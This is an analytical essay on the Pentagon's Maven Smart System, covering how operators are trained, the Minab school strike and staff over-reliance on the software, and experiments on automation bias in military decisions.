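NGA employs only a small share of Maven's users. The others learn it mostly from their own service or headquarters. In March 2026 the US Army announced a standard eight-hour operator course, and by June it listed the course at six hours.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, develops computer-vision models and other military AI. The Maven Smart System, usually shortened to Maven, is the platform where people view the models' results and decide how to act on them. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place and now builds the platform.

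### From a data feed to a fire order

Maven puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

In the harbour case, Maven marks the vehicle for an analyst to check and later ranks the forces that could hit it. After a person approves, Maven can send the target and the fire order straight to the Army's artillery control system, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of error but also a moment when another person would have looked at the target.

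Maven's language models answer questions about documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions until 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude during a dispute with the company. NATO's version of Maven works with any model, including those of Mistral and Meta. An operator may therefore learn what mistakes one model makes and later have to use a different model through the same interface.

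### From one corps to 100,000 users

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. The Corps and its contractors then revised the software every 90 days, testing it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By 2022 Maven was central to the Corps's targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

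The deputy secretary of defense decided in March 2026 to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In September a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NGA's director had reported 20,000 in May 2025.

Many of Maven's newer users may never work on targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also serves people who work on logistics, readiness and budgets. The Marine Corps files its situation reports through it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The term "Maven users" can therefore include both supply clerks and targeteers, even though the stakes of their work are very different.

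### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which more than 2,000 staff had supported. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of what Maven saves.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They left out details of Maven's performance because the system was in operational use. The paper gives no target counts, times or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell what "matched" means. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the comparison in 2026 and credit it to joint work with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but add no data.

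The two numbers may also count different things. The 2,000 people could include some who helped the 2003 cell from elsewhere, while the 20 apparently exclude the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. The Corps was running exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The pace of strikes on Iran in 2026 makes a large reduction in labour easy to believe, but the comparison does not show how many of the targets are correct.

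A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object to a bad target. Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people split that work, each person has 72 seconds per target, and no one else reviews the decision.

The Corps's soldiers seem to have learned when to distrust the software. When they noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This calibrated reliance is the most encouraging part of Probasco's account. But these soldiers had years of exercises, with engineers beside them who taught them the system and took their complaints. A soldier who first uses Maven in 2026 will usually have much less help.

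In tests made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Corps. Those figures are now out of date, and the Pentagon has not published comparable ones for the current models.

### What the Army teaches

The Army began its Maven training with a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026. Under the plan described in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026), instructors would then write the eight-hour operator course. The Command and General Staff College would add Maven to its core curriculum for mid-career officers, and the Army would eventually merge all of this into a single System Training Plan.

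| Course | Length | Intended for | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Leader Overview | 2 hours | Senior leaders | An overview of the system |
| Basic Operators | 8 hours as announced, 6 by June | Soldiers who run the system | Maps and layers of data |
| Basic Builders | 5 days | Instructors, then soldiers who make tools for their units | Loading data, building applications, a final project |
| Advanced Builder (in development) | 10 days | Selected soldiers | Automated data feeds and advanced applications |

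The length of the courses depends on how technical the work is rather than how serious a mistake would be, so a commander who approves strikes could take the shortest one. Training builders thoroughly makes sense because a fault in a dashboard or an AI assistant affects everyone who uses it. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes a student in the May pilot who wanted to automate the writing of operations orders and have AI reproduce the expertise of more than 250 specialists, but acknowledged that he did not yet know how.

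Graduates of the advanced course will receive an Additional Skill Identifier, a code on a soldier's personnel record. This identifier is a qualification in the sense used for targeteers. The Army has announced nothing similar for operators.

In June, a team taught the operator and builder courses to 12 soldiers from a support unit in Puerto Rico that was about to deploy. The operator course covers basic mapping and data layering, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). Soldiers also get a manual with 70 tutorial videos and an AI assistant that answers questions about procedure.

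The Army's public descriptions of the operator course mention no test or pass mark, so it is unclear whether anyone can fail. They also list no lesson on how Maven's models make errors, although an instructor may well cover it. The course is standardised, and the Army has announced no separate version for people who handle targets. A targeteer may still need certificates in coordinate measurement and civilian harm, but neither covers how to judge a Maven label.

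Six hours of map training may have been about right for the support unit, because its soldiers needed to show where friendly units were and keep a dashboard running, and a colleague could correct most mistakes. The same training would poorly prepare someone to decide whether a vehicle is a launcher.

### Marines and NATO staffs

Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps widened access to Maven so that every command, including the reserves, can have accounts. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that training materials were already online but the Corps had not yet published its full implementation plan. Marines need a Maven account before they can take Palantir's lessons, because the lessons are inside Maven, according to Semper Admin Portal's *SI and Data Management Training*, an online guide for Marines. The same guide's *Basic AI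 Course (Mandatory)* explains that Marines must also take a general AI course, but only once, and that it lasts about 45 minutes.

NATO trained more than 100 people on the Maven Smart System at its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway in August 2025, with one version of the training for general users and another for developers. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) mentions no exam. In March 2026, a NATO admiral discussing the system told Janes that his staff were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

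NATO's Maven reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability three months later, on 22 June. A NATO security board also accredited it for the classified network, clearing it for real missions as well as exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Both decisions concern the software, not the skill of the staff who use it.

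### What a short course can show

Six hours is long enough to test whether someone can use the interface. Testing whether they can catch the software's errors is much harder, because a careless operator will also catch some by luck.

Suppose the Army wants to be 95 percent confident that an operator catches at least 90 percent of wrong labels. With the planted-error test described for coordinates, the examiner needs an unbroken run of catches. Someone who catches exactly 90 percent would find two in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For 29 in a row the probability is:

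0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

That is just under 5 percent, so an operator who finds all 29 has met the standard. A run of 28 is slightly too short, because the probability would be 0.052.

The table shows the same calculation for other test lengths, assuming that one label in ten is wrong and that the operator spends 20 seconds on each label.

| Planted errors, all caught | Catch rate the examiner can be 95 percent confident of | Labels to check | Time |
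|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55 percent | 50 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | At least 74 percent | 100 | 33 minutes |
| 29 | At least 90 percent | 290 | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 59 | At least 95 percent | 590 | 3 hours 17 minutes |

A quick end-of-day exercise containing five errors is therefore very weak evidence of an individual's ability, even if that person gets a perfect score. The 29-error test would fit into a six-hour course but would take up more than a quarter of it.

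The test would also fail many good operators. An operator who catches 98 percent of errors would still miss at least one of the 29 planted errors about 44 percent of the time. A test with 46 planted errors and one allowed miss would be just as strict, but the same operator would pass it about 77 percent of the time. The errors would have to vary too, because an operator who can't read night images could catch every mistake in a test made from daytime ones.

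The Army could use a shorter test to evaluate the course rather than individual soldiers. If 12 soldiers each faced five errors, the test would provide 60 trials in about 15 minutes. Instructors could give it before and after the lessons, with different images, to get a rough idea of whether the class had improved, but they would still not know which soldiers to trust with launcher labels.

### The case for training people while fielding the system

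Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for Maven, told Stenson that the system was arriving so fast that "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible." The support unit in Puerto Rico did not yet have access to Maven but would need it on deployment. If the Army had delayed the course until it had a validated exam, those soldiers would probably have used Maven anyway, with less preparation.

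The growth in users is another reason to keep courses short. Maven gained about 80,000 users in the 16 months to September 2026, or 5,000 a month. Teaching them in classes of 12 would take more than 400 classes a month. Training local instructors and recording videos are sensible responses.

This is a strong argument for giving everybody a short course soon, but less so for letting everybody who has taken one approve targets. Probasco describes how Maven can already restrict data and change its screens according to a user's role. The Army could give new users the map after six hours but lock the controls for confirming detections or sending targets until they pass a test for the job. Few people would need the longer test, and the supply clerks would not have to wait for it.

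Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support fast adoption and want commands to use such software in real operations, partly so that experienced users can teach others. They also expect it to bring new risks. Officers have learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check the information they receive, but they may stop if they believe that the software "already cross-checks everything". That belief is also relevant to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may allow too little time or too few people for the judgements that people still have to make. If the system then failed, the smaller staff might be unable to do the work without it.

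The paper adds that nobody yet has good tools for warning operators when an AI output is likely to be wrong. It calls for well-designed screens, trained and certified operators, continuous testing, and retraining of both the algorithms and the people. It also recommends that the Pentagon send expert support teams to the combatant commands. Such a team could give a new headquarters some of the help that the XVIII Airborne Corps got from its engineers. The paper does not specify how long training should last or what a certificate should test, and its recommendations are based on case studies and experience rather than a trial with operators.

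Some of the information these systems need is about the proficiency of personnel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software that finds two available jets and two available pilots for a mission with a particular missile. Unless somebody has entered the pilots' qualifications, the software cannot check whether they may use that missile. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets, and would leave that task to experienced people. A user who takes Maven's top-ranked option after a six-hour course may not have that experience.

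The older methods also had serious faults. Staffs kept target lists in spreadsheets, and a planner with an out-of-date copy could attack a site already moved to the no-strike list. A shared, current list would prevent that mistake without requiring extra skill from the operator, although the entries would still have to be correct.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published a study with the news site The Intercept in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Project Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

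| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

More frequent strikes account for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike.

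Neither change can be attributed to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes that it is nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role.

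The study weakens any claim that early Maven visibly made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, but it cannot rule out that deaths would have been higher without Maven. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The study also has no data on how the operators trained, so it cannot separate the effects of poor skill from those of poor software or looser rules. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, but that figure is not specific to Somalia and does not measure the accuracy of the 2026 models.

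Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the model's detection was correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test made up of mislabelled vehicles would not have prepared an operator for this case, because the software had correctly detected a vehicle and someone still had to identify the people inside.

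## The Minab school strike and what staff expected of the software

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using the Maven software to prepare its strikes. Some of its staff reportedly expected the software to warn them when the intelligence on a target was out of date, but it did not warn them about the school.

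Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14 adults). Bloomberg reported after an investigation that at least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

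The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But by March, The New York Times (2026) reported, a preliminary military investigation had found that an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nearly every detail of how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

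### How a school stayed in the target database

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the Guard base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report from July. Just Security adds that the watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened, the walls were blue and pink, and there was a sports field on the asphalt. An image from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard, according to Yuan (2026), who covered CNN's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The school had also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

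One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both.

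Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. No public account explains what the reviewers looked at. If they compared the entry only with older records, each new review date would have made a false entry look more trustworthy.

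The analyst in 2019 had the skill that the harbour case calls for, but recorded the finding where targeteers could not see it. For about ten years the mistake stayed at level 2, where someone could have reversed it by editing a record, until the war raised it to level 4.

### The last days before the strike

As the war approached, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Central Command's staff and the intelligence analysts could not update every entry, so they began with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to American forces and could move. Yuan reports that they left many "low-tier" entries unchanged, including the school's.

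Both databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, according to Cohen in the later CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

Vetting is meant to catch this kind of error, but The Decoder describes it as optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

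According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people would also normally review the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. A serious weakness of this arrangement is that the tool best suited to finding changes runs only after a person has noticed something odd. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for the comparison.

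Until 2025, Central Command also had a civilian-harm team that might have asked what the building was. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for such teams at the combatant commands, including staff who would analyse the civilian environment, according to Just Security. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan.

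American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each review took ten minutes, one civilian-harm specialist would need 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, or almost seven days without a break, while ten specialists could finish in under 17 hours. The smaller team could therefore have examined only a fraction of the list, even if commanders had asked it to.

The cuts reduced training as well as staff. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, had taught basic civilian-harm mitigation to 212 people from Central Command and other organisations before the administration sidelined the work, The Intercept (2026) reports. Officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the 2022 plan and may have been violating federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), which describes the findings of the DoW Office of Inspector General's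 *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

Current and former officials said in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They were judging a year of operations rather than this strike. A specialist who trusted the database could also have missed the school, although analysing civilian life around a target would have given them a reason to look at a recent image.

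Officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the DIA. The certificates for coordinate measurement and collateral damage estimation would have offered little protection, because neither covers identifying the building.

### What some staff thought Maven checked

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon is blaming AI, goes too far because the Pentagon has published no findings and its spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg. The summary omits how many people held this expectation, what their jobs were and where they got the idea.

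A user who sees a target's record beside a satellite image on Maven's map might understandably assume that the software has compared the two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned about this kind of assumption.

"Checking the intelligence" could mean several different things, and each would have required different data.

| Check | What the software would need | What it might have shown at Minab |
|---|---|---|
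| Is the entry old? | The date when someone last verified it | A reminder to look again, much like the one for other Iranian targets |
| Do other intelligence records disagree? | A connection to the tool that held the 2019 note | One analyst's doubts about this building |
| Has the building changed? | Old and recent images, and an instruction to compare them | A fence, new entrances and a sports field |
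| Do public sources describe the site? | Access to maps, websites or business listings | The name of a school |

A user who knows that Maven performs one of these checks might assume that it performs them all. Hawley's term for this is a poor mental model, which the Patriot tactical director near Karbala may also have had.

This mistake differs from accepting a false label. When Maven draws a yellow box around a refrigerated truck, the analyst at least has a label to check. At Minab, staff would have had to question the absence of an alert, which could mean that the software had checked and found nothing or that it had never checked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar ambiguity when the aircraft did not answer their IFF challenge.

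Tests built on planted false labels would not find people with this misconception, but a test about the software's checks could. An examiner can be certain which checks a given version of Maven performs, but not how a building is currently used. The examiner could list ten possible checks and ask operators and commanders which ones the software makes. A practical exercise could then include an outdated record that triggers no alert, to see who looks at a recent image anyway.

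### People, data or AI

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the strike. They said the base was a deliberate target from a list that staff had compiled over decades, while the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

This is good evidence that the false entry existed long before anyone used Maven in the war, but weaker evidence about how staff used Maven in February. The article appeared in March, months before the detailed reports from CNN and Bloomberg, and much of it describes what the military normally does rather than what it did at Minab.

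Later accounts give the software a larger role. Erfan lists over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials had already said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

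These accounts do not necessarily conflict with Albergotti's. Maven could have taken an old entry from the database and included it among the proposals for the first day. People would then have made the error, and the software would have helped pass it on. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but a person relying on a false record would still have approved the strike on the school.

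Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The point about data is reasonable, since the company did not create the DIA's entry. The point about deficiencies also supports the claim that staff misunderstood the product. If Maven was not meant to find deficiencies in the intelligence, anyone who relied on it for that misunderstood what it did.

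CNN's reporting complicates this, because The New Arab says the warnings about old data appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Some software could therefore already flag an entry's age, although it is not clear that this platform was Maven. The reports are consistent if the warnings applied to Iranian entries in general and nothing on screen singled out this building. A general warning, which gives staff hundreds of targets to recheck, is much easier to ignore than a message that a particular site listed as a naval facility has a playground.

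The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, whatever the software does. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### What might have saved the school

An instructor could have taught operators in a few minutes what Maven did not check, and even a six-hour course has room for that. An operator who understood it would at least have known that someone still had to compare the record with a recent image.

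But according to CNN's sources, the commanders already had warnings that the data were old. Better-trained operators could have changed the outcome only by objecting and persuading a hurried commander to listen. The mistaken belief about Maven may have made the warnings easier to ignore, because commanders who held it would have expected a later check to catch the bad entries. No source says that the commanders reasoned this way.

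The military may also have had too few people skilled in targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The screen could have helped correct the staff's misconception by showing "not checked" wherever the software had made no comparison. It could also have shown the age of the imagery, which was seven years according to the New York Times. For the commanders, a control like Patriot's Weapon Safe might have worked better than another warning. Maven could hold back any target whose entry had not been updated until a named officer accepted the risk for that site. Officers with hundreds of such targets might still approve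 them all without checking, but Maven would record who approved each one.

More time would have helped only if people had used it to look at new evidence. Reviewers had years before the war and still did not change the entry. In February, commanders could have gained time simply by postponing strikes on all fixed, low-tier targets until someone had checked a recent image. The school building could not move, and Central Command had later opportunities to strike. It had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. However, the delay would have given the Guard time to move people and equipment out of its bases.

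Better data would have interrupted the events that led to the strike at the earliest point. If the 2019 tool had fed data into the official database, reviewers could have seen the analyst's doubt seven years before the strike, when nobody was rushing. Somebody would still have had to act on it, and the connection would not help with buildings that no analyst had noticed. There may be many such buildings, because some target data the military used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

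On the reported facts, either connecting the databases or postponing strikes on low-tier targets whose information had not been refreshed would probably have saved the school. Training operators probably would not have been enough. Training matters more when a building has changed and nobody has recorded the change, because the only protection may then be an operator who knows that the building has not been rechecked.

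### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

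The new flags could save a lot of work. Suppose a target list has 1,000 entries, ten of which have become civilian sites, and an analyst needs half an hour to recheck each one. Rechecking everything would take 500 hours. If Maven flags eight of the ten, plus 5 percent of the other 990 by mistake, analysts would have about 58 entries to recheck, which would take 29 hours.

Two civilian sites would remain on the list without a flag. If the staff would otherwise have had no time to recheck anything, the software has still prevented eight mistakes. But if they would have rechecked the whole list and now examine only the flagged entries, it has introduced two. The improved version may therefore make the old misconception more tempting, because Maven now does check the intelligence, though imperfectly.

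Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst agrees with a flag and removes a school from today's target list, the false entry may remain in the database for the next planner unless someone also corrects it.

Neither Erfan nor The Yeshiva World mentions any change to operator training. The Army's standard Maven course was not a response to the strike, since the Army had begun preparing the course's instructors in February. Even experienced users would benefit from a new lesson, because dozens of software changes have altered what Maven checks. Someone who learned the system in January could now repeat a comparison the software already makes, or rely on the software for one it still does not make.

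### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school site. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment, the review that follows a strike. The DIA would normally carry out a third stage, studying all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Central Command had not ordered that stage by early July, according to Cohen. Three sources considered this highly unusual. A US official replied that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time.

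An officer from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted the findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens to those doubts afterwards.

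In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report, which had been nearly finished for months, would be published after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

The secrecy also affects people inside the military. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews with service members, Cohen's sources said, while commanders who could have learned from them were still launching strikes. The Patriot crews of 2003 likewise never received the findings from field tests. Maven instructors who cannot see the interviews have to rely largely on press reports to explain what users misunderstood at Minab.

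## Experiments on when people over-rely on AI, and whether training helps

Some of Central Command's staff reportedly trusted Maven for a check it did not perform. One incident can't show how common such trust is or whether training would have prevented it. Experiments are better suited to answering these questions because researchers control when the advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it anyway.

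*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. How often people agree with an AI measures neither. The largest experiment on a military task has a version of this problem.

### What a little knowledge of AI does

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and each aircraft was partly hidden.

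After participants gave each first answer, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

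Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Most influences on switching were small. Harder rounds raised switching towards the AI's answer by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points. People who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer 18 percent of the time, compared with just over 25 percent for people who got none right.

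The result most relevant to training concerns what people already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity with AI (mostly what they had heard or read), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and everyday applications), then combined the three scores. The table shows the predicted chance of switching after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
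|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it more than they should, and people with a lot of background know when to check it. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

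The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for its right-hand end is thin. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people got full marks on the quiz. The regression behind the last row of the table has this form, where x is the combined score:

change in the log-odds of switching = 1.289x − 1.547x²

This curve peaks at a score of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. It falls to 16 percent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the survey, it gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for complete beginners. So the survey is decent evidence that people with a little background switch more, but weak evidence about experts.

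Switching also doesn't always show over-reliance, because half the advice was right, and a person who drops a wrong answer on good advice has used the adviser properly. The paper's appendix offers a better clue, from people who did badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes that affected whether an answer was right were corrections, roughly what blind switching would produce. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were. More knowledge apparently helped people judge when to follow the advice.

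A few hours of general instruction could bring a wary beginner to the peak of over-reliance and leave her there. The Marines' 45-minute AI course and the Army's six-hour Maven course are both short enough to raise this concern. But the rise on the combined scale is only five percentage points, and the study didn't assign people to learn about AI, so those with more background may have differed in other ways. The index also measured general exposure to AI, not instruction in a particular model's errors, such as which trucks it mistakes for launchers. The finding is a reason to be suspicious of courses that teach only what AI can do, but it gives little reason to abandon training.

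### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel higher and used an AI adviser whose advice was useless. Participants played the operator of a drone visiting 12 sites. At each site, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried.

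Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. A robot also introduced itself and said it could make mistakes. Participants then gave an answer and rated their confidence. The robot agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

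| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A physical robot influenced people no more than a projected one, and a plain machine that answered in a text box changed their minds 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an animated humanoid. People were more likely to change their answers when they were unsure to begin with. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't. People were also less willing to change an answer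 from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

These numbers are alarming, but applying them to a targeting cell would be a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real military procedure. Its most artificial feature is that participants could not check their answer, because the symbol was no longer in the picture. An imagery analyst who doubts a label can zoom in on the vehicle or ask for another image. The experiment therefore most closely resembles the position of someone who must approve a recommendation without seeing the evidence, such as a commander choosing among three ways to strike a shed. Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was random.

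Untrained people may also defer to AI more than professionals do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared practising tutors with participants recruited online, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the online participants were wrong 75.5 percent of the time, and even the tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time.

### Cadets, officers and analysts

In the closest military comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

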